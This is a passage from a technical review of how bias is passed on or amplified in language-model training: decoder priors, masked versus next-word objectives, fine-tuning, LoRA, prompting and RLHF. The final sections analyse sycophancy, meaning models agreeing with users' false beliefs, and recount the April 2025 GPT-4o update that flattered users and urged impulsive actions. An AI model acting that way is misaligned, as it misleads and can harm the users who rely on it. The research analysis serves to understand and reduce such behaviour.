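| Conformers: training data | 68% | 72% | 68% |
| Conformers: internal language model | 64% | 63% | 64% |

The transformer's internal language model amplified the masculine skew in the data by 5 to 10 points, but the Conformers reduced the skew by 4 to 9 points. Conti and colleagues write that the internal language model amplifies the skew, which is true only of the transformer. The difference between the transformer and the Conformers can't be attributed to the encoder type, because the systems also differ in how many languages they cover and in who built them.

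The probabilities this method measures may not reflect those the decoder would give for an unknown speaker, because the decoder was never given an all-zero encoder output in training. Earlier words in a translation can also affect the probabilities by revealing the gender. The transformer's internal model gave the masculine form a probability of 85% to 88% for words that the full system made masculine, but only 58% to 71% for words it made feminine.

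The transformer's decoder had a stronger masculine lean than the Conformers' decoders, but the transformer translated women's speech more accurately. It chose the correct form for 77% to 81% of feminine words, compared with 39% to 50% for the Conformers, whose output followed their decoders' lean more closely. For a word in one recording, the masculine form "diventato" made up 57% of the training occurrences, and the transformer's internal model gave it a probability of 85%. With the audio, the transformer gave the feminine form "diventata" a probability of 99%. Masking parts of the recordings showed that the transformer often detected the speaker's gender from the sound of the word "I".

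Sharing one estimate among many words could give the decoder a general masculine tendency, but it would not raise the average. The transformer's extra 5 to 10 points therefore need another explanation, which the study does not test.

### Masked and next-word training

All these systems learned by predicting the next word. Masked models, such as BERT, instead learn by predicting words hidden from a text, using the words on both sides. Both objectives minimise log loss, so with unlimited data and capacity either kind of model would copy the skew in its training text. In practice the two kinds could still differ, for example because a next-word model learns from every word in a text, while a masked model learns only from the hidden ones.

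Most comparisons of masked and next-word models can't isolate the effect of the training objective. *Dutch CrowS-Pairs* (Strazda and Spanakis, 2025) tested both kinds on pairs of sentences in which one was more stereotyped than the other. It calculated which sentence was more probable under the masked models, but used a prompt to ask the next-word models which of the two situations was more likely. The models also had different training data, so a gap between their scores could come from the data or the test as easily as from the objective.

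*Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-controlled comparison. The researchers trained pairs of transformers at several sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Each pair had one masked model and one next-word model, with the same training data, layers and training schedule. They then had the models choose a male, female or neutral pronoun for sentences that mention an occupation.

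Both masked and next-word models chose male pronouns too often, the next-word models slightly more so. The masked models chose neutral pronouns much more often than the next-word models did. Larger next-word models used fewer male pronouns than smaller ones, but the masked models showed no steady trend with size.

Weller and colleagues attribute the neutral pronouns to the masked objective. The paired models were trained on the same data, which rules out the most common alternative explanation, but two others remain. First, a masked model uses the words on both sides of a blank, while a next-word model uses only the words before it, so the paired models also differed in how information flows through the network. Second, the researchers scored the models differently. They had the masked models fill in a blank, but for the next-word models they compared the probabilities of whole sentences,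 which also depend on how well the later words fit each pronoun.

In both cases, the researchers counted only the top choice, so a small difference in probability could become a large difference in the results. They also did not count pronouns in the training text, so the experiment compares the two kinds of model but does not show whether either amplified bias. The training data are public, so other researchers could add that count.

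Masked training also creates a decoding problem that next-word models don't have. Diffusion language models such as LLaDA and Dream use masked prediction to write whole texts, starting with a row of blanks and filling in a few at a time. Decoding therefore requires a rule for which blanks to fill first as well as which words to use. LLaDA's default rule draws a word for every blank and keeps the words with the highest probabilities. If the model gives "he" 60% and "she" 40%, a drawn "she" is less likely to be kept than a drawn "he", and if it isn't kept, the program draws again later. Che and colleagues estimate that this rule multiplies the odds of the likelier option by about 2.3 in LLaDA, which would turn the 40% into 22%.

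Researchers compared the gender of the protagonist in generated stories with the probabilities the model gave before it had written anything. They measured how fast the odds in the stories rose with the odds in the model, on a logarithmic scale where exact sampling has a slope of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the slope was 1.80 for LLaDA and 2.97 for Dream when the program used the words it had drawn to choose which blanks to fill. The slopes fell to 1.53 and 2.33 when it chose the blanks without regard to those words. The rule for choosing blanks therefore accounts for about a third of the excess over 1 in each model. The low temperature probably accounts for much of the rest, since it would give a slope of 2 for a single choice between two words.

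The order in which a model fills in blanks has a separate effect on the gender of its characters. LLaDA gave a manager a 66% probability of being a woman, but only 21% of its stories about managers had a female protagonist. Favouring the likelier option should have raised the share of women above 66%. Che and colleagues found that when the model fills the most certain blanks first, it tends to write words that suggest a man before it reaches the first pronoun. For occupations where LLaDA started out balanced, men's share was 55% when it filled one blank at a time and 80% when it filled four at a time. When the researchers instead drew the pronoun first, from the model's own probabilities, the slope was 1.04 for LLaDA and 1.05 for Dream.

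## Fine-tuning and the biases inherited from pretraining

Developers adapt nearly every pretrained model before people use it, so the final bias could come from pretraining, the adaptation data or both. For example, OLMo 7B wrote about women far more often after instruction and preference tuning, but it partly kept its ranking of occupations by share of women. Experiments on the source of bias have reached opposite conclusions. In one, models mostly kept their own patterns of bias when researchers swapped the instruction data. In others, the data for the final task explained most of the bias, and changes to the pretrained model had little effect.

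### Swapping the instruction data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) covers 32 cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgement that psychologists first described in people. One is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number that someone has just mentioned. To test for it, the researchers asked a model what share of a company's testing equipment to assign to a project. They then repeated the question, but first asked whether the share should be more than 74%. The score is the difference between the two answers, scaled to run from −1 to 1, and is positive if the model errs in the way people do.

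Itzhak and colleagues took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and Google's older T5-11B, and tuned each on both of the instruction datasets that the models' developers had used. OLMo's set, Tulu-2, consists of conversations, while T5's set, Flan, combines more than 1,000 language tasks. The researchers repeated all four combinations with three random seeds, which determine such things as the order of the examples. If the instruction data shape the biases, OLMo and T5 should have similar biases when both are tuned on Flan, whereas if pretraining shapes them, OLMo's biases should be similar whether it is tuned on Flan or Tulu-2.

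Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is, regardless of its logic. The table shows the scores for logically valid arguments. The retrained models' scores are averages over three seeds.

| | Before tuning | Developers' tuned version | Retrained on Tulu-2 | Retrained on Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.04 | −0.32 (Tulu-2) | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5 | −0.03 | 0.50 (Flan) | 0.08 | 0.10 |

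Swapping the data changed the scores by only 0.02 or 0.03, and each model kept its own direction. Neither model had much belief bias before tuning, so the bias was not simply carried over. Itzhak and colleagues propose that pretraining leaves a "latent" bias that appears only after tuning. The scores are consistent with that idea, but also with a difference in how the two networks learn from instructions.

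The rise in the retrained T5 was only about a quarter of that in the developers' version. To save computation, the researchers used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning and trained on 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. Full fine-tuning on all of Flan might have changed OLMo more, so the experiment may understate the influence of instruction data.

To compare all 32 biases at once, the researchers treated each model's scores as a point in 32-dimensional space and tested which way of grouping the points fitted best. For each point, let *a* be its average distance to the others in its group and *b* its average distance to the points in the other group. Its silhouette score is

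(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*),

which is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 if the grouping is meaningless.

| Models grouped by | Average silhouette | Distance within groups | Distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Random assignment | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Only the grouping by pretrained model did significantly better than chance. In a finer analysis with 6,000 scores per model, both groupings did significantly better than chance, with values of 0.066 for grouping by pretrained model and 0.034 for grouping by instruction data.

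The results support the claim that pretraining mattered more than fine-tuning, but the groups overlap heavily. Models with the same pretraining were only 11% closer together than models with different pretraining. Some scores also varied widely with the random seed. After tuning on Tulu-2, OLMo's bias towards the status quo was −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 with the three seeds.

In this experiment, "pretraining" also covers several differences between the models. OLMo predicts the next word with a single network, whereas T5 has a separate encoder and decoder and learned mainly by filling in missing stretches of text. The models also differ in size and pretraining text, so the experiment cannot show whether architecture, objective or data made the difference.

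A second comparison narrows the possible explanations because its two pretrained models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, both predict the next word and are similar in size. Itzhak and colleagues tested three versions of each, which outside developers had fully fine-tuned on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, another set of conversations. These also grouped by pretrained model. However, six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the split by pretrained model would come out best by chance one time in ten.

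These experiments provide little evidence about social bias. Stereotyping was one of the 32 biases measured, but its average score stayed between −0.06 and 0.02 in all four combinations of model and data, so there was hardly any stereotyping to trace.

### The bias transfer hypothesis

Studies of social bias have more often pointed to the fine-tuning data. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested the "bias transfer hypothesis", that stereotypes in a pretrained model carry over into harmful behaviour after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a masked language model, on two tasks: predicting people's occupations from over 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed, and detecting toxic comments among about 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

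For occupations, they compared how often the classifier correctly labelled women's and men's biographies. It was 1.3 times as likely to classify a surgeon correctly if the biography had originally used "he" rather than "she". Such a gap can amplify a skew in the data. If 15% of the surgeons in the data were women, only 12% of the surgeons the classifier correctly identified would be women.

Steed and colleagues altered RoBERTa before fine-tuning by adding random noise, by using an algorithm to remove gender associations from its internal representations, or by replacing all its weights with random ones. The gaps after fine-tuning hardly changed. Even with random weights, which removed the effect of pretraining, the pattern across occupations was almost the same, with a correlation of 0.93. The correlation was weaker for the toxicity task, at 0.64.

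A regression then compared the influence of the pretrained model with that of the task data.

| Change | Associated change in the fine-tuned classifier |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa's preference for one pronoun with an occupation falls by 0.3 on a logarithmic scale | 0.5% rise in women's recognition rate relative to men's |
| 10% more of an occupation's biographies are about women | 6.5% rise in the same ratio |
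| RoBERTa's associations with an identity term become more negative by one standard deviation | 3.7% more false alarms for comments with that term |
| 10% more of the term's mentions are in toxic comments | 6.3% more false alarms |

Biases before and after fine-tuning were correlated, at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for toxicity. Steed and colleagues attribute most of this correlation to stereotypes that appear in both the pretraining text and the task data. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated the work with BERT and also found that skew in the task data mattered more than bias from pretraining on both tasks.

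But balancing the task data did not remove the gaps. When Steed and colleagues discarded biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of men and women, the pattern of gaps barely changed (a correlation of 0.94). Baksi and colleagues got the same result, which contradicts their abstract's claim that even slight changes in how often words occur together have a significant effect. The balanced biographies still contained clues to gender, such as the word "mother". Removing the 75 common words that BERT placed closest to "he" and "she" reduced the gap in every occupation. Wang and colleagues had earlier found that balancing the labels on photographs similarly left unlabelled clues in the pictures.

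The toxicity task is the clearest example of when pretraining matters. Steed and colleagues deleted every comment that mentioned certain identity terms, such as "gay", so the classifier could learn nothing about those terms from the task data. The original pattern of false alarms disappeared without pretraining (a correlation of 0.09) but remained almost intact with it (0.93). RoBERTa had apparently learned from its pretraining text to associate those terms with abuse.

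### Corrections that survive fine-tuning

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that correcting a model for bias before fine-tuning it can help, which should not happen if fine-tuning overwrites most of what came before. They first fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect hate speech while penalising it for relying on words such as "Muslim". They then discarded the final classification layer and fine-tuned the model again on new data, without the penalty.

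The table shows how much the false-positive rate differed between 25 identity terms, summed over all the terms. GHC is a collection of social media posts, and Stormfront is a collection of posts from a white-supremacist forum.

| Training | One half of GHC, then the other | Stormfront, then GHC | GHC, then Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final dataset only | 21.5 | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Both datasets, no penalty | 17.7 | 14.0 | 8.3 |
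| Both datasets, penalty on the first | 10.0 | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Final dataset only, with penalty | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

Extra training on hate speech reduced the differences even without a penalty (second row). In the middle column, this accounts for 6.0 of the 7.8 points of improvement, and the remaining 1.8 points are smaller than the variation between runs. The penalty had a clear effect only when both halves of the data came from the same source. Applying the penalty during the final training worked much better in all three cases.

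The method also failed in some settings. A model trained first on occupations and then on matching pronouns to people had a larger gender gap than one trained only on matching pronouns (9.3 points compared with 8.0). When Jin and colleagues tried to correct for identity terms and dialect together, one version produced a larger spread of false alarms than the same two-stage training without correction.

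These results are compatible with those of Steed and colleagues because the two groups made different corrections. Jin and colleagues trained the whole network to do a closely related task without relying on identity terms, so the second round of training could build on what the network had already learned. Steed and colleagues removed a gender direction from RoBERTa's representations, which did not teach the model how to recognise an occupation such as surgeon.

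### Why the results differ

A simple calculation can explain much of the disagreement. Suppose a model has learned from pretraining that 90% of surgeons are men, and that this estimate has the weight of 1,000 examples. A developer then fine-tunes the model on data in which 60% of surgeons are men. If the new estimate is a weighted average of the two figures, it moves closer to 60% as the number of fine-tuning examples about surgeons increases.

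| New examples about surgeons | Men among the model's surgeons |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 63% |

In the first row, the developer may have added a million examples about other things, but the old association remains, as it did when Steed and colleagues deleted all comments with identity terms. The third row also shows a problem with measuring amplification in adapted models. The output is 15 points more skewed than the task data and 15 points less skewed than the pretraining data, so a researcher who looks only at the task data will report amplification even though the model has exaggerated neither dataset's skew.

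The total number of examples cannot explain the disagreement by itself. Itzhak and colleagues used about 350,000 instruction examples, close to the number of biographies Steed and colleagues trained on. But every biography links a description of a person to an occupation, while most instructions probably have no bearing on anchoring or belief bias. A weighted average of old and new associations also does not fully describe how real networks behave, because it does not predict that OLMo and T5, which both started with almost no belief bias, would move in opposite directions.

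Experiments with images support the view that relevant data matters. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, pretrained one ResNet-50 to tell men from women and others to recognise features such as hats. They then fine-tuned each network on 1,024 celebrity photographs to recognise 11 other attributes. For four of the 11, the network pretrained on gender had a larger gap in false positives between men and women. It was more likely to inherit bias when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender and harder to recognise than gender. This fits Hall and colleagues' finding that networks rely on group membership when it is easier to recognise than the class.

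The effect of pretraining faded as the researchers added data. The starting network stopped mattering after about 512 photographs for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. With fewer photographs, they could still counteract the inherited bias by choosing which ones to use. In one case, raising the share of photographs that expressed the correlation from 20% to 30% almost halved the bias without reducing performance. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training Is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang et al., 2023) likewise found that a very small fine-tuning set without the bias can produce a more robust model than a large, varied set with it.

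Salman and colleagues found that some pretrained biases persisted even when the fine-tuning data did not contain them. They had frozen part of the network, so fine-tuning could not change it. Wang and Russakovsky retrained every layer, and they suggest that this is why their results differ.

### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and prompting

Frozen weights are also the main difference between the common ways of adapting a language model. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to some of them. If *W* is a matrix of weights with *d* rows and *k* columns, the adapted model uses

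*W* + *BA*,

where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and the rank *r* is small. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 8 means training about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Prompting changes no weights at all.

*On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same data, using two image models and the language models Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B. The two methods reached similar overall performance and neither was consistently fairer, even though LoRA might be expected to preserve more of the pretrained bias, or to serve small groups worse because it has less capacity to fit them. On photographs of faces, LoRA was less fair than full fine-tuning with the smaller image model, but not with the larger one. LoRA's rank made little difference once it was high enough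 for the model to do the task well.

Their translation experiment comes closest to testing for bias inherited from pretraining. Turkish pronouns do not mark gender, so a model that translates into English has to choose between "he" and "she". After training on balanced translations, both language models chose the two about equally, whether trained with LoRA or full fine-tuning. After training on stereotyped translations, they mostly reproduced the stereotypes. Llama-2 reproduced them less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, while Mistral reproduced them about equally with both. Under either method, then, new data can override the pretrained balance if they bear directly on the choice of pronoun.

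Ding and colleagues also asked the models to infer the gender of reviewers from 50,000 restaurant and business reviews that did not clearly indicate it. With yes-or-no questions, the fully fine-tuned Llama-2 answered "Yes" more than 99% of the time, and the LoRA version answered "No" 99% of the time. Reversing the question's meaning did not change either model's usual answer. A researcher who asked only one version would have concluded that the two methods produced opposite gender biases.

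Later work suggests that the methods differ at most slightly in how strongly they imprint new data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared them on three language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, each trained on documents about one narrow topic. Full fine-tuning left slightly stronger traces of the topic in the models' internal activity, though these traces do not measure social bias. For image models, Sukumaran (2024) found in *FairLoRA* that whether reducing bias requires a higher rank depends on the pretrained model, the dataset and the task.

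Prompting appears to preserve the pretrained pattern much more closely. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) gave four language models sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun, and tested which person each model took the pronoun to refer to. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often a model chose that occupation when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she", first using the model's raw word probabilities and then using a prompt that posed the question. The two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model.

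As with the straight-line fits for Stable Diffusion and CLIP, a high correlation does not show whether the bias has grown or shrunk. In Llama 3 70B, the average gap between "he" and "she" fell from 22.0 to 9.9 percentage points when the researchers added the prompt.

The high figure may also partly reflect the test itself. Sivakumar and colleagues used the same sentences and the same measure before and after prompting, whereas Steed and colleagues compared pronoun preferences in short sentences with errors on full biographies. With their test, Sivakumar and colleagues found even higher correlations, 0.98 and 0.99, between two base models and their instruction-tuned versions, whose weights had changed. The contrast between 0.94 for prompting and 0.43 for fine-tuning on biographies therefore cannot be attributed to the method of adaptation alone. None of these experiments compares all three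 methods on the same model and task.

The effect of a prompt depends on what it contains, as the results for Llama 3 8B show.

| Prompt | Average gap | Correlation with the unprompted pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 27.8 points | 0.98 |
| 100 examples that follow stereotypes | 30.6 | 0.97 |
| 100 examples that go against stereotypes | 20.6 | 0.92 |
| The same kind of examples, mostly about the most biased occupations | 15.1 | 0.91 |
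| A statement that most workers in the two occupations go against the stereotype | 9.3 | −0.47 |

Most of the pattern remained even with 100 contrary examples, but one explicit statement about the occupations in question partly reversed it. With the question alone, the average gap was 48.7 points when the pronoun could refer to either person and 7.3 points when the sentence contained information showing which one it meant.

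The remedies worked better in some models than in others. A stronger statement, that all workers in the two occupations go against the stereotype, reversed the pattern in both Llama models and in Mistral 7B, with correlations between −0.56 and −0.80, but the correlation in Falcon 40B stayed at 0.87.

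## Learning from human preferences

An ideal next-word predictor copies the skew in its training text because copying minimises log loss. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces log loss with an objective under which even a perfectly trained model can turn a mild preference into a strong one. Whether RLHF increases or reduces a bias depends mainly on which of the model's answers people reward.

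### From comparisons to a new model

RLHF usually starts from an instruction-tuned model, which becomes the reference model. This model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people choose the better one.

The developer then trains a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score *r*, to predict those choices. The usual assumption, called the Bradley-Terry model, is

P(people prefer A to B) = exp(*r*(A)) / [exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))].

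If 70% of people prefer A, its reward is higher than B's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

Finally, the developer trains the language model to write answers with high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Training maximises

average reward − β × KL(model, reference).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(model's probability / reference model's probability) over the answers that the model writes. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability. A small β makes the penalty weak, so the reward has more influence. (Some papers use β for the inverse of this quantity. Here a smaller β always means a weaker penalty.)

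If the model can represent any distribution and training finds the best one, the result is

P(answer) ∝ P_ref(answer) × exp(*r*(answer)/β).

A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) explains that DPO aims for the same solution but does not actively enforce the penalty during training, so it can overfit more easily.

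### Counting the same preference twice

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that this solution generally does not match people's preferences, even with a perfect reward model. Suppose a user asks for a drink suggestion. The reference model suggests coffee 70% of the time and tea 30%, and 70% of people prefer the coffee answer. The final odds of coffee are

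(odds in the reference model) × (odds among people)^(1/β).

At β = 1, the odds of suggesting coffee are (7/3)² = 5.4, so the model suggests it 84% of the time. At β = 0.5, the odds are (7/3)³ = 12.7, or 93%. Both figures are higher than the 70% preference for coffee in the reference model and among the people, because the solution multiplies the two preferences together.

| Coffee in the reference model | People who prefer coffee | Result at β = 2 | Result at β = 1 | Result at β = 0.5 |
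|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 84% | 93% |
| 70% | 50% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 70% | 30% | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| 50% | 70% | 60% | 70% | 84% |
| 99% | 30% | 98% | 98% | 95% |

The result is guaranteed to match people's preferences only if β = 1 and the reference model is evenly split, as in the fourth row. Xiao and colleagues also prove that replacing KL with other measures from the same family does not remove the problem. Stopping training early reduces the problem, but the training target is still wrong.

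Whether 84% is an error depends on how we interpret the comparisons. If 70% of people prefer coffee, an assistant that makes one suggestion per user might reasonably suggest coffee every time. Xiao and colleagues want the model's answers to follow the 70/30 split, but only for questions of taste or opinion with no single correct answer. Comparisons are even weaker evidence of how often a group should appear in the model's output. People who choose the better of two stories about a programmer are not stating how many programmers should be men, so the reference model and its training text are better baselines than the share of men among the winning stories.

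### Preference collapse

Without a penalty, the best policy always gives the answer with the highest reward, so an answer preferred by 51% of people is given 100% of the time. The penalty prevents this, but if the reference model already strongly favors the minority's answer, the penalty preserves that bias. In the last row of the table, most people prefer tea, but the model still suggests coffee at least 95% of the time.

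Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for cases where minority preferences almost disappear, mainly those involving the one-sided reference model. Raheja and Pochhi use it for training without a penalty.

To test whether real reference models are this one-sided, Xiao and colleagues generated two answers to each prompt with Llama-2-7B and with OPT-1.3B, an older, smaller model. The reference model often gave one of the two answers nearly all of their combined probability, while the reward model was more evenly split. They suggest that length may be the reason, since a long text is usually far less probable than a short one. If so, the test is weak evidence about the models' opinions. Thousands of different texts can recommend tea, so a model could favour one coffee answer over one tea answer by 99 to 1 and still recommend the two drinks equally often.

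Their correction, called preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied answers. Training then maximises the average of

*r*(answer) − ln P(answer).

This average equals a constant minus KL(model, P*), where P* is the distribution proportional to exp(*r*). It is therefore highest when the model equals P*, which assigns coffee a probability of 70% regardless of the reference model's split.

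However, the reference model also keeps the text fluent, which matters because most possible strings of words are nonsense. When the researchers applied the correction directly to OPT-1.3B, its perplexity (lower is better) was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. They therefore applied the correction only to answers that the reference model assigned a high enough probability, and kept the usual penalty for the rest.

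This version reduced the mismatch between the model's preferences and the reward model's by 29% for Llama-2-7B (at β = 1) and 41% for OPT-1.3B (at β = 0.1). With the β values swapped, the best reductions were 13% and 24%, respectively. Compared with standard RLHF, the corrected Llama model wrote answers more than twice as long. Its answers were also less varied by the researchers' own measure (0.79 compared with 1.05), although the correction is meant to encourage variety.

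Even a perfect version would match the reward model and therefore copy any bias in people's choices.

### A preference for familiar text

People's choices may be biased towards the text that the reference model already favours. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and relate it to findings in psychology that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. They model the reward as

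*r*(answer) = quality + α ln P_ref(answer),

where α is the strength of the preference for familiar text. Putting this into the RLHF solution gives

P(answer) ∝ P_ref(answer)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality/β).

Among answers of equal quality, a positive α has the same effect as lowering the sampling temperature to 1/(1 + α/β). In the coffee example, if α = 1 and the drinks are equally good, familiarity alone makes 70% of people prefer coffee. The exponent 1 + α/β is then 2 at β = 1 and 3 at β = 0.5.

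To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a set of answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and tested whether people found the more probable answer more helpful. Using probabilities from two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, they estimated α at 0.57 and 0.65, both clearly above zero.

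This is good evidence that people rate probable text more highly, but weaker evidence that familiarity is the reason. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and the clearer one may also be more probable. The estimates also cannot be used directly in the formula to predict how much a model will sharpen, because they are based on the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer.

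Other research suggests that preference training narrows a model's output. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work in which instruction tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. For 40% to 79% of the questions in a truthfulness test, a model's answers to the same question all had essentially one meaning after that training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that outputs after ordinary fine-tuning can be too similar or too varied, depending on the model and dataset.

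The training data can also narrow the output independently of the objective. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes how researchers traced one model's tendency to write about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose asking the model for several answers with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee, instead of a single answer. In creative writing, this made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. But asking for several answers without probabilities may sometimes be enough. When people rated the variety of jokes from 1 to 4, single requests averaged 1.83, plain lists 2.93 and lists with probabilities 3.01. Probabilities made more difference for poems, where the averages were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39 respectively. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that adding probabilities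 did about as well as a plain request for many answers, or worse.

None of these diversity scores measures the balance between groups. Typicality bias, like a low temperature, favours the most probable texts, which do not necessarily belong to the more common group.

### Agreement with a user's belief

Sycophancy in this research means agreeing with a user's stated or implied belief even when that belief is wrong. The bias in the data is therefore people's tendency to choose agreeable answers, not a link between a group and a role. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the conditions under which training makes a model agree with users more than its reference model did.

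Let *A* be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. For a single prompt, the RLHF solution implies

change in agreement rate = Cov(*A*, exp(*r*/β)) / average of exp(*r*/β),

where the covariance and the average are over the reference model's answers. Agreement rises if the covariance is positive, which means that agreeing answers have a higher average exp(*r*/β). The covariance can also be written as

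*p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀),

where *p* is the reference model's agreement rate, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the averages of exp(*r*/β) for agreeing and correcting answers.

Suppose the reference model agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer has a reward 0.5 higher than every correcting one. Agreement rises to 41% at β = 1 and 54% at β = 0.5. If the reference model agrees only 1% of the time, the same reward difference raises agreement to 1.6% at β = 1. A model that already gives correcting answers a high probability therefore becomes only slightly more sycophantic with this reward difference.

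If the penalty is strong, whether agreement rises or falls depends only on which kind of answer has the higher average reward. If it is weak, a few exceptional answers can reverse the change. In one example, the reference model agrees half the time. All agreeing answers have a reward of 1, while 99% of corrections have a reward of 0 and the other 1% have a reward of 5. Agreement rises to 60% at β = 2 but only to 52% at β = 1, and it falls to 3% at β = 0.5 because the model learns to write the rare high-reward corrections.

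#### How people's choices shape the reward

The reward model can learn whether to favour agreeing or correcting answers only from comparisons between the two. Shapira and colleagues prove that if people's choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, the log odds that people prefer the agreeing answer, averaged over these comparisons, equal the gap in average reward between the two kinds of answer.

The learned reward can favour correction even when people choose agreement in most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers win 60% of their comparisons, and the tenth is so bad that it loses 99%. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.1. The reward gap can also have the opposite sign from the average log odds if people's choices deviate enough from the Bradley-Terry model, relative to the size of the bias.

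Balancing the topics would not remove this kind of bias. If people prefer responses that match the user's beliefs, the reward model can learn to reward agreement even from a dataset with equal numbers of prompts on each side of an issue.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that people might favour agreement because it seems supportive or because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. They offer this as an untested conjecture.

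#### Testing the reward

Researchers tested three public reward models on prompts in which a user suggests an answer or challenges the assistant's answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the supportive answers had the higher average reward. The share was similar for all three reward models, which ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

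That share could overstate sycophancy. The instructions changed the style of the answers as well as their content, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model might simply give higher scores to an encouraging tone. One of the listed prompt templates also has the user suggest the correct answer, so a higher reward for agreement is appropriate there.

They next optimised for reward with a simpler method, best-of-N, which draws N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. The share of sycophantic answers rose with N on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This agrees with the theory but is not very surprising, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and chose the answers. However, the prompts were sorted using answers from a different language model, so the reward model's preference at least carried over from one model's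 answers to another's.

A version of the test model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its instruction-tuned starting point. This comparison involves actual training, but it does not isolate the effect of rewarding agreement.

#### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. On prompts with a false belief, the developer subtracts

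λ = max(0, β ln(*m*₁/*m*₀))

from the reward of every agreeing answer. In the example with a reward gap of 0.5, λ is 0.5 and the agreement rate stays at 30%. If training would have reduced agreement anyway, λ is zero. Of all the models that agree no more than the reference model does, the corrected one is closest in KL to the model that ordinary RLHF would have produced.

The penalty leaves the reference model's sycophancy in place. It also requires software that can detect agreement and identify false beliefs, and a model might learn to exploit that software's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty, though they cite earlier work in which subtracting a similar signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

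### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April because it flattered and agreed with users too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

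That explanation fits the theory, because changing the weight given to a reward signal can reverse the direction of training. Suppose the main signal scores corrections 0.5 higher than agreement, and user ratings score agreement 1 higher than corrections (invented figures). If the developer adds the ratings with a weight of 0.25, corrections still come out ahead by 0.25. With a weight of 0.75, agreement comes out ahead by 0.25, although neither signal has become more biased. User ratings also come from the people who wrote the prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect that arrangement to produce the most sycophancy.

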